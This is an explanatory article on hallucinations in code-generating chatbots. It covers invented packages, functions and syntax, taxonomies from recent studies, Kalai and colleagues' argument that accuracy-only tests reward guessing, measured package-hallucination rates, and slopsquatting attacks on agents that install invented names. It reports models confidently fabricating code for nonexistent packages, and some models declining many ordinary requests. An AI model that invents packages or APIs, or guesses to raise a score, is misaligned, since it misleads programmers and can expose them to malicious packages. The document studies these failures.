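# Hallucination in code-generating chatbots: invented packages, functions and syntax, and whether prompt wording reduces it

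## What counts as a hallucination in generated code

A code hallucination is generated code, or a statement about code, that relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true. It may be a package that nobody ever published, a function missing from a real library, an option a command does not accept, or syntax the language never had. Hallucinations from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and from coding tools that run the same models in a programmer's editor, tend to look just like the real code around them.

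### How a chatbot writes code

The chatbot runs on a large language model. Google's *LLMs*, a page from an introductory course, describes such models as learning patterns from massive datasets and generating text from probabilities. They work in tokens, which are usually pieces of words. Product Talk's *How Does ChatGPT Work?* gives the example of "tokenization", which might split into "token" and "ization". At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Raschka's *autoregressive text generation* points out that each token can be chosen only after the previous one exists.

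A chatbot generates a package name the same way it generates a comment, as a series of likely tokens. It doesn't look anything up unless it has a search tool or something similar. In *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, published in Communications of the ACM, the security researcher Joseph Spracklen describes how a model can start a package name with tokens that no real package name begins with.

Whoever deploys a model usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question, and the model continues from both. According to Product Talk, this is why the same Claude model can answer the same request differently in two coding tools, Claude Code and Cursor. A company that wanted its assistant never to guess would normally put that rule in the system prompt.

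Most programs depend on code that other people wrote. A package is a named, installable unit of such code, and a registry is a public index that programmers install packages from, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. npm has about 4.2 million registered names and PyPI about 857,000, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Anyone with an email address can register a new name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

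An API is the set of functions, parameters and types that a library or service offers to programmers. For example, the npm package dotenv has a small API for reading settings such as passwords from a file named `.env` and passing them to a program. According to its documentation, a programmer installs it with `npm install dotenv`, loads it with `require('dotenv')` and calls its function `config`. A parameter is a value that a function accepts, often under a fixed name. In `config({ path: '/custom/path/to/.env' })`, the option `path` gives the file's location.

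### Hallucinations and bugs

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that most types of bugs in AI-written code also occur in code written by people. It treats hallucination as the exception, a problem particularly relevant to AI. But the categories overlap, since programmers would traditionally classify a call to an invented function as a functional bug. Only a small proportion of the studies in the survey name hallucination as the cause of the bugs they report.

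Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, distinguish bugs from hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what it relies on. A quicksort, a standard sorting procedure, has a bug if the step that splits the list uses a wrong bound, because the algorithm is real and correcting the bound fixes the code. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination because the module does not exist and debugging cannot help until something else replaces it. A program that claims to carry out "Jordan-Perron breakthrough factoring" is also a hallucination, since that algorithm exists only in the request.

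Whether an error counts as a hallucination does not depend on how hard it is to fix. *Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `df.remove_nulls()`, a call to a method (a function attached to an object) that the Python data library pandas does not have. Only this invented method is a hallucination, although an experienced user would replace it with the real one, `dropna`, within seconds, while the wrong bound in the quicksort might take an afternoon to find.

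Misuse of a real function can be a borderline case. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a function meant to find the point farthest from a reference point, which requires the length of a vector. The model wrote `np.abs`, a real function in the numerical library NumPy that returns the absolute value of each component. For the vector (3, −4) it gives (3, 4), but the length is 5. Zhuo and colleagues call this intent misuse and distinguish it from hallucination, which they illustrate with an invented Java method, `setCubic`.

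Dasu and colleagues count such a case as an error if the chosen function could meet the requirement under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model's output attributes behaviour to the function that it does not have. The same line of code can therefore be either, depending on the comment next to it. For example, `np.abs` on its own could be read as an error by someone thinking of points on a line, where absolute value and length are the same. It is a hallucination if the comment above it describes the result as the length of any vector.

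Their definition also covers both permanent falsehoods and ones that could later become true. A procedure that decides whether any given program will ever stop cannot be written in any language, but somebody could publish a missing package tomorrow. Churilov therefore judges each name by whether the package existed when the model produced it, so an invented name still counts as a hallucination if someone registers it later.

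### The package dotenv-vault-lite

Dasu and colleagues built a benchmark of requests that no correct code can satisfy. One cites a deadline and asks how to load settings from a file with the npm package dotenv-vault-lite, which does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, answered with an install command, a basic example, a longer example with options, a TypeScript version and a security tip about not committing `.env` files to the project's shared history. In all, 16 of the 17 models made the same mistake of treating the package as real.

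Much of this answer would be correct for dotenv, a real package that also has a function `config` with options `path`, `encoding` and `debug`, and whose documentation also advises against committing the `.env` file. The code that Dasu and colleagues reproduce works if "-vault-lite" is deleted from it. The longer name resembles that of another real product, dotenv-vault, a command-line tool that dotenv publishes for keeping `.env` files in step across machines and team members, run with commands such as `npx dotenv-vault@latest push`. The answer looks like dotenv's manual under a name derived from dotenv-vault, though it is impossible to tell from the text whether the model arrived at it that way. A reader who knows dotenv would see little to be suspicious of.

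A programmer who ran the install command would get an error from npm. If somebody had since registered the name, the programmer would install that person's code instead, which is the basis of an attack called slopsquatting.

### Where the fault surfaces

Dasu and colleagues sort hallucinations by the earliest point at which ordinary programming tools would detect them. Code with a syntactic hallucination cannot be parsed as a valid program. Code with a semantic hallucination parses, but it tries to install, import or call something that does not exist, such as dotenv-vault-lite. Code with a factual hallucination can run without errors, and only a name, a comment or the surrounding explanation is false.

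Erfanian and colleagues match four forms of semantic hallucination to the errors Python raises. An invented method produces an AttributeError, an invented parameter a TypeError, an undefined variable a NameError, and a nonexistent import an ImportError. Python raises some of these only when it reaches the line containing the mistake, so an invented method in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed for a long time. JavaScript may raise no error at all, because a function that takes a set of options, as `config` does, often ignores any it does not recognise.

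One request in the benchmark that could lead to a factual hallucination asks for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. This is impossible because exact counting needs memory that grows with the number of distinct items. A model could answer with the ordinary method, which stores every new item, and add a comment saying that memory use stays constant. The program would run and give the right count, but the comment would be false. In the study, 43% of hallucinations were factual and 47% were semantic, so a tool that only checks whether names exist would miss a large share of them.

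Dasu and colleagues rank factual hallucinations as the most severe of the three types because running the code doesn't reveal them. This ranking needs qualifying for package names. A nonexistent package is easy to detect because the install command fails, but once an attacker registers the name, the command succeeds without an error.

### How the model behaves

The second classification concerns what the model does when it hallucinates. Applied to the request for dotenv-vault-lite, the four behaviours look like this:

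| Behaviour | What the user would receive |
|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | Complete code for dotenv-vault-lite, with no caveat |
| Hedged compliance | A remark that the package may not exist, then the code anyway |
| Task substitution | Code for another package, such as dotenv, with no mention of the switch |
| Degenerate output | A skeleton, placeholders, repeated text or no answer |

A reply counts as a refusal if it says the package does not exist and stops there, or if it openly suggests dotenv instead. A warning followed by the requested code does not count. Dasu and colleagues made this a fixed rule, which matters for any attempt to reduce hallucination through instructions, because a model can warn users much more often without producing any less invented code. A model that corrects a typo in the name of a real package and uses that package has answered correctly.

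Confident fabrication was the most common behaviour, at 66% of hallucinations, but the exact share is somewhat uncertain. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned the labels, and when it and a human labeller agreed that a response was a hallucination, they agreed on its behaviour only 67% of the time. They agreed much more often on where a fault would surface, giving the same label for 29 of 30 responses.

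### How far the term stretches

Researchers disagree on how broadly to define hallucination. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, include syntax violations, crashes, wrong logic and even poor code quality, such as lines that can never run. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, count any code that fails to solve the stated problem, whatever the cause. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses much the same definition.

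Such a broad definition has a practical advantage, since tests show that code is wrong far more readily than they show why. But the resulting figures are a poor measure of how often models invent packages, functions or syntax. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use many different libraries, Voronkova and colleagues found that as few as 5.9% of solutions were correct. By their definition, the other 94% or so were hallucinations, including those with only ordinary mistakes.

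Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, take a narrower view. They start from a textbook definition of hallucination as a response unfaithful to the facts of the world, and for code they take those facts to be existing libraries, APIs and the context the user supplied. They therefore count nonexistent libraries, functions and parameters, but exclude syntax errors because these resemble mistakes of grammar and violate only "internal language constraints". *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) likewise limits the term to code that looks plausible but relies on fabricated, nonexistent or unsupported elements. Erfanian and colleagues exclude wrong logic and outdated functions because they wanted only faults that a computer could confirm by running the code.

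Excluding syntax errors makes sense for a missing bracket, but less so for a keyword that the language has never had. Both stop the program from parsing, but the keyword is an invention, and someone debugging the code would have to replace it with a real feature. Dasu and colleagues count fictional language features for this reason, along with made-up build flags (options for the program that turns source code into something a computer can run). Miranda-Pena and colleagues measure hallucination by counting four Python errors: attribute, import, type and module-not-found. That count misses invented keywords, which Python reports as syntax errors. It can also include ordinary bugs, such as adding a number to a piece of text, which raises a type error.

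### Two ways to count invented packages

Studies of invented packages avoid most of this dispute, because a name is either on the registry or not. They still have to decide what to divide by. The mention-level rate is the share of all the package names a model gives that do not exist. The generation-level rate is the share of all its responses that contain at least one nonexistent name. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests, and no response contains more than one invented name:

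| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests declined | 0 | 60 |
| Package names given | 200 | 50 |
| Nonexistent names | 10 | 5 |
| Mention-level rate | 10 / 200 = 5% | 5 / 50 = 10% |
| Generation-level rate | 10 / 100 = 10% | 5 / 100 = 5% |

A package named by Model B is twice as likely to be invented as one named by Model A, but a request to Model B is half as likely to return an invented package.

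Churilov found a reversal of this kind among five models he tested in April 2026. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention-level rate, 5.02%, and the lowest generation-level rate, 2.15%. It declined or returned no usable code on 31.51% of the prompts, and those responses contain no package names. Dividing by only the prompts it answered gives about 3.1%, which would put it in the middle of the five. This comparison is rough, because the prompts it answered may have been easier or harder than the rest.

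Long lists cause a different distortion because they carry more weight in the mention-level rate. If one response names ten packages, five of them invented, and another names a single real one, the mention-level rate is 5 out of 11, or 45%. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also reports an average in which each response counts equally, which is 25% in this example. Labels also vary between studies. *PackMonitor* (2026) uses "package hallucination rate" and "response hallucination rate", while *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) uses "Package-HR" and "Sample-HR" for the same pair. The model-editing study adds the share of answers that name at least one real package, because a model that stops naming packages would score zero on both rates.

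## Why a model guesses a name instead of saying it does not know

A chatbot with no information about a package could say so, but it often produces a plausible name or manual instead. The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by rewarding some answers over others. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors even if everything in the collection is true, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

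### Errors from error-free text

The argument starts by comparing two tasks, writing valid text and recognising it. Take all the plausible texts of some kind, leaving out gibberish, and divide them into V valid ones and E errors. Now set a test in which half the items come from the valid training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell which is which. Any base model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. An item counts as valid if its probability is above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

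error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that it judges wrongly. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the 1/E threshold and the share of the training text that those texts account for. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

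The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often the model writes an error with how often the test presents it. The judge wrongly accepts any error to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. The test presents each such error only 1/(2E) of the time, so the model writes it at least twice as often. The judge can also wrongly reject valid text, which happens when the model gives that text a probability of 1/E or less. A calibrated model gives all the texts at or below this threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. At most V of those texts are valid, so they account for at most V/E of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

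The inequality holds for any base model if the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, which should make the model err more often. The inequality is informative only if δ is small and wrong possibilities far outnumber right ones, which makes V/E small. The same formula covers answers to prompts, with V as the largest number of valid replies to any one prompt and E as the smallest number of wrong replies to any one prompt. Suppose that each request for a package has 10 valid replies and 1,000 plausible wrong ones, and that a well-calibrated model misjudges 20% of the test items. It would then give a wrong reply at least 39% of the time.

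Misclassification stays high where no pattern separates true from false. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a second inequality. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, and that "I don't know" is also a valid reply. Let N be the number of training examples and s the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

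error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That minimum is rounded; with 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the formula gives about 19% for a billion training examples and about 8% for a million. Training data repeats country capitals many times, so the share seen once is close to zero and the formula sets no minimum error rate for them.

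Some researchers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable, as the title of *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) states. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models, since a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can abstain when uncertain. The reply is correct, but such a program would be of little use to a programmer. The practical question is how many good answers a model must give up to avoid the bad ones. By the first inequality, a model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must also have a large δ, so post-training has to move it away from the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

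### Tests that reward a guess

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gives partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

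One of the nine is SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 programming problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. A model gets credit for a problem if its change to the code passes the project's tests. A change that calls an invented function will normally fail, but it scores no lower than a reply of "I don't know the function's name".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the paper's revised version in Nature, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors.

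A safeguard that reduces wrong answers can make a model look worse when it is judged by accuracy alone. In February 2026, researchers had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also lost accuracy.

These results show that the tests favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from developers pursuing test scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it often abstained. Post-training can also encourage guessing more directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a model trained on their ratings inherits this preference. Models that grade other models tend to favour longer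 answers, even when these contain mistakes. These preferences can reward a long, fluent and confident manual for a package that does not exist.

### Stating the price of a mistake

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put the scoring into the question. Each question would carry an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a stated threshold t, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it has an expected score of

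p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose that a programmer asks for a function in a little-used library and the model is 60% sure of the name:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
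| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a wrong answer at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula and the Nature version both give 3. A penalty of 3 would be suitable when a wrong name does three times as much harm as a right one does good. It may be too strict for a function name that fails as soon as the programmer runs the code, and too lenient for a package that an agent (a model that acts through tools) will install without asking anyone, because an attacker could have registered the name.

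In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A company that deploys a coding assistant could state one for all its users in the system prompt, but it would still have to choose a single number for many different kinds of mistake.

### From birthdays to package names

No rule determines which of many plausible software names somebody has registered, just as no rule determines a person's birthday. A model therefore has to learn most names one at a time, and it has few examples to learn from when a library is rarely used.

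But software names also follow conventions. If a library has functions called `read_csv` and `read_json`, a programmer can guess what its function for XML files would be called, if it has one. The singleton inequality assumes that answers are independent of one another, so its lower bound does not strictly apply here, but the first inequality doesn't need this assumption. Naming conventions help a model produce real names it has rarely seen, but they also make invented names convincing. That makes E large and real names hard to tell from invented ones.

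The singleton explanation also fits popular packages poorly, because manuals, tutorials and other people's code mention them repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar case, references to books and articles. Few of these should be singletons, because authors list their work in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. In this respect, packages are more like article titles than birthdays. Singletons may account for some invented functions in obscure libraries, but they are a weak explanation for invented packages in areas that the training data covers well.

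*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, published in July 2026, attributes invented package names to a model's weak ability to distinguish valid names from invented ones in the context of a particular task. The paper calls this ability the package-validity boundary. Its example is a request to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for Python packages that work with the tools of the weather-forecasting centre ECMWF. The answer included two valid packages, cffi and iris, and two that do not exist, ecmwfr and pyeawr. Because the model evidently had some relevant knowledge, the paper concludes that a lack of package knowledge is not the whole explanation.

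This is similar to the valid-or-error test in the first inequality, but it emphasizes context. To find a model's boundary, the researchers compare the scores of tokens that could begin an invented name with those of tokens that could begin a valid one, just before the model starts its list. A high score for the invented names means an error is already likely before the model has written any names.

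Their remedy, a small edit to the model, offers some support for this view. It reduced the mention-level rate by 65.4% on new requests for package recommendations, although the added parameters took up only 731 KB on average. That is less than one byte for each name on PyPI, far too little to store the registry, so the edit must have worked mostly with what the model had already learned. The edit may have worked partly by steering the model towards safer and better-known packages.

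### Knowing a fact and using it

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, question more generally whether models hallucinate because they lack knowledge. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Many of the errors occurred even where the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

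Hu and colleagues give the example of a question that describes a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still answer Einstein, because his name and the theory appear together so often in training text. The researchers say such a common association can outweigh the detail that decides the question. They also derive this mathematically, but only by assuming that the wording of the question does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, and this assumption already implies much of the result. The experiment does not depend on it.

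Models could fail in the same way when asked about packages that do not exist. In training text, a question about how to use a package is usually followed by instructions, since people rarely write tutorials for nonexistent software. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate in the study by Dasu and colleagues, but when asked how to clean user-supplied HTML with @secure-io/sanitize, a package that does not exist, it described a lightweight library from Microsoft and gave an install command. The false attribution to Microsoft makes the package look trustworthy, and an application would rely on this code for its security.

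The first inequality in Kalai and colleagues' paper still holds, because it does not depend on why the model misclassifies. The causes they list include missing facts, poor models and prompts unlike the training data. But the remedy depends on the cause, because a better question might help a model that has the relevant fact and does not use it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names inside the model

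*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) examined models using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. It found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises an entity as one it can recall facts about. Artificially changing these patterns could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

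The patterns came from a base model, but they also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training used an existing ability to recognise unfamiliar names rather than creating a new one. The patterns for unknown entities also seem to disrupt how later parts of the model pass facts about a name forward to the answer.

Extending this to packages is conjecture, but it would help explain why so many models treated dotenv-vault-lite as a real package. Most of the name is familiar, and if its parts trigger recognition, the model may proceed as though the whole name were familiar. Likewise, a model could recognise a real library without having learned its functions.

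*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* reports a finding by Yu and colleagues (2024) that recall sometimes fails because the model's lower layers hold too little information about the subject, and sometimes because its upper layers select the wrong detail. In code, the first failure might lead the model to invent a function in an obscure library, and the second might lead it to use a function from a similar library.

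### What this predicts for prompt wording

An instruction such as "do not guess" can raise the confidence that a model requires before it answers, but it adds no facts about which packages exist. So it helps only if the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

Take a model that answers 100 questions about function names, 70 of them correctly. An instruction then leads it to decline 30. The result depends on which 30 it declines:

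| | No instruction | Confidence separates right from wrong | Confidence is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 60 | 49 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 10 | 21 |
| Declined | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| False-answer rate (share of answers that are wrong) | 30% | 14% | 30% |

In the last column, the instruction reduces the number of wrong answers from 30 to 21 but also removes 21 correct ones, so each answer the user receives is as likely to be wrong as before. A study that reported only the generation-level rate would show an improvement. If the model were more confident in its inventions than in its correct answers, the false-answer rate would rise.

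Even a well-calibrated model may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. In this example, 70% of the answers are right, so a model that gave every answer a confidence of 70% would be perfectly calibrated. It would answer everything at a threshold of 0.5 and decline everything at 0.75.

On factual questions, inconsistency between a model's answers can help identify wrong ones. When GPT-5 abstained on questions it answered inconsistently, its wrong answers fell by about 30 percentage points and its right answers by only 7. It is less clear that an instruction alone can make a model use this signal. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The differences were a sign of uncertainty, but the model answered each time. Stating the penalty for wrong answers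 did not fully solve the problem either. When Kalai and colleagues wrote penalties of 3 and 9 into the questions, four leading models scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

The findings of Hu and colleagues suggest a different use for prompt wording. If a model can correctly answer that a package does not exist when asked directly, but does not make this check when asked for code, then telling it to check each name first might reduce inventions without making it more cautious about everything else. This could not help with a name the model has no information about, since its answer to the direct question would also be a guess.

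## How often models invent software packages

The simplest way to measure how often models invent packages is to give them thousands of ordinary programming requests and look up every package name in their replies on the registry. Real packages could satisfy nearly all of these requests, so the errors do not come from trick questions. Two large studies did this with the same prompts about two years apart, and the rate of invented packages hardly changed for the best models.

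### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 for *We Have a Package for You!*, a paper they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Three of the models were commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo). The other 13 were open models, which anyone can download, including versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral.

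Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, the researchers had another model, Llama-2 70B, turn each description of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm into a request for code. Fourteen models each answered about 19,200 prompts in Python and as many in JavaScript. Two more models, which specialize in Python, answered only the Python prompts. This produced 576,000 code samples.

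Code alone does not reliably show which packages it needs, because an import statement names a module, and the package containing that module may have a different name. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways. They searched the replies for install commands, which only 7% contained. They gave each piece of code back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages it required. They also showed the model the original request again and asked which packages would be useful. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account for general readers, explains that a programmer whose code fails because a package is missing might well ask such a question.

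The models named packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 cases (19.7%), the package was missing from the registry for the requested language. These cases included 205,474 distinct names. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26% in Python and 36% in JavaScript.

Spracklen and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, because someone may already have registered some of the invented names, which would then count as real. But the figures could also have been pushed up by the instructions for listing packages, which required the reply to begin with a package name. This ruled out answering that the code needed no packages or that the model could not identify a suitable one.

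The models wrote install commands unprompted, so these offer a partial check on whether the required lists affected the rates. GPT-4 Turbo gave 1,381 package names in Python install commands and invented 3.8% of them, close to its overall Python rate of 3.6%, so the lists do not seem to have made much difference for that model. They may have mattered more for weaker models, since 12 of the 13 open models had a lower Python rate in install commands than overall. CodeLlama 7B's rate, for example, was 16% in install commands and 26% overall.

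Most of the invented names were not misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues counted how many characters would have to change to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two changes away, while 48.6% needed six or more. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Only 0.17% were packages that had been removed from PyPI, so deleted software explains very few of the inventions.

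Models that used a wider range of package names also tended to invent more of them. In Python, all 16 models invented packages at higher rates on topics that had become popular within the previous year, which their training data covered less.

### Whether the same name comes back

An attacker who registers an invented name needs the model to produce it again. To test whether models repeat invented names, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and repeated each one ten times with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. The models produced the original invented name all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and between one and nine times in the other 18%.

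Temperature settings may partly explain this split. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely one. In the main experiment, the researchers used a temperature of 0.7 for writing code and 0.01 for listing packages. If the repeat test used the same settings, a list made directly from the prompt would be almost identical each time, while a list made from newly written code could change with the code. Most chatbots run at 0.7 to 1 by default, so their users might see the same invented name less often.

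Spracklen and colleagues tried ways of preventing the software from choosing unlikely tokens, ten in all, and the rate of invented packages rose slightly. Unlikely tokens therefore cannot be the only source of invented names. For many prompts, an invented name seems to be the model's most likely answer. Very high temperatures do add errors. At the maximum setting, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its packages, and some open models invented more than half.

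Different models usually invented different package names in 2024. Of the distinct invented names, 81% each came from only one of the 16 models, even though several of the models belonged to the same family.

### The same prompts in 2026

In April 2026 Churilov gave the prompts to five newer models, which he says were released between October 2025 and March 2026. He collected one reply per prompt from each model, 199,840 in all. In November he checked the package names against the live registries and published figures that replace those in earlier versions of his paper. The models invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they named, and 2.2–3.4% of their replies contained at least one invented package.

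DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a mention-level rate of 4.8%, so the large gap seen in 2024 between commercial and open models had disappeared among the leading models. Churilov did not test small open models.

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention-level rate, and only its many refusals give it the lowest generation-level rate. The last column below shows the rate among only the prompts that each model answered, calculated from Churilov's figures:

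| Model | Mention-level rate | Generation-level rate | No usable code | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

Among answered prompts, GPT-5.4-mini was still less likely than Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent at least one package, even though a higher share of the packages it named were invented. Sonnet named about 50% more packages per answer, which gave it more chances to get at least one wrong.

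The refusals Churilov counted include empty replies and the reply "none", which could be correct for a Stack Overflow question that needs no code, so a refusal does not necessarily mean that the model lacked an answer. He also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. At a higher setting, it might have answered more prompts or answered them differently.

The overall rates look much like those of the commercial models in 2024, but this conceals opposite changes in the two languages. These are the mention-level rates from both studies:

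| Model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested in 2024** | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| GPT-4 | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| **Tested in 2026** | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% |

All five newer models invent JavaScript packages less often than GPT-4 Turbo but Python packages more often. Churilov suggests that models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's, which mix underscores, hyphens, dots and single words.

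Part of the change could come from how the two studies collected names. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked for lists of packages, while Churilov took names from import statements and install commands in the replies. In Python, the name in a correct import can differ from the package's name. Churilov removed the cases he could identify, and Python still did worse than JavaScript. But he notes that rarer mismatches remain in his count, which would raise the Python rates more than the JavaScript ones.

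The kind of prompt that leads to more invented packages also changed. In 2024, 15 of the 16 models had a higher Python rate on Stack Overflow questions than on the prompts written by Llama-2. In 2026, all five models had higher rates on the Llama-2 prompts. Pooled across models, the rates were 4.8–5.4% on those prompts and 2.3–3.1% on Stack Overflow questions. The earlier study required a package name even when a question needed none, which may explain some of this change. Newer models may also have been trained on more discussion of the Stack Overflow questions. The prompts themselves have been public since January 2025, so they could be in the training data too, which would make the 2026 rates too low.

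Even a 3% rate adds up over a day's work. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of containing an invented package, a programmer would have about a 50% chance of receiving at least one within 23 answers. In practice the risk depends on the topic. A programmer who uses only well-known packages may rarely see an invented one, while someone working with obscure or recent software may see many.

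These studies measure what a model writes in a single reply. An agent that runs install commands might replace an invented package when the install fails, leaving no invented name in the finished program. But if an attacker has registered that name, the agent could install the attacker's package. Neither study compared prompts with and without a warning against guessing, so they don't show how such a warning would affect the rates. No similar count appears to exist for models released since mid-2026.

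### Names that every model invents

Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in his study but 42% of the times a model used an invented name. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

Of the 104 names, 54 are one character away from a registered package. Churilov suggests two reasons why models produce the same names. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of its module, and companies train their models on much of the same public text. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far. Four of the npm names begin with `@ember/`, a prefix that belongs to the developers of the web framework Ember.js. An attacker can't use these four names because only those developers can register packages under the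 prefix.

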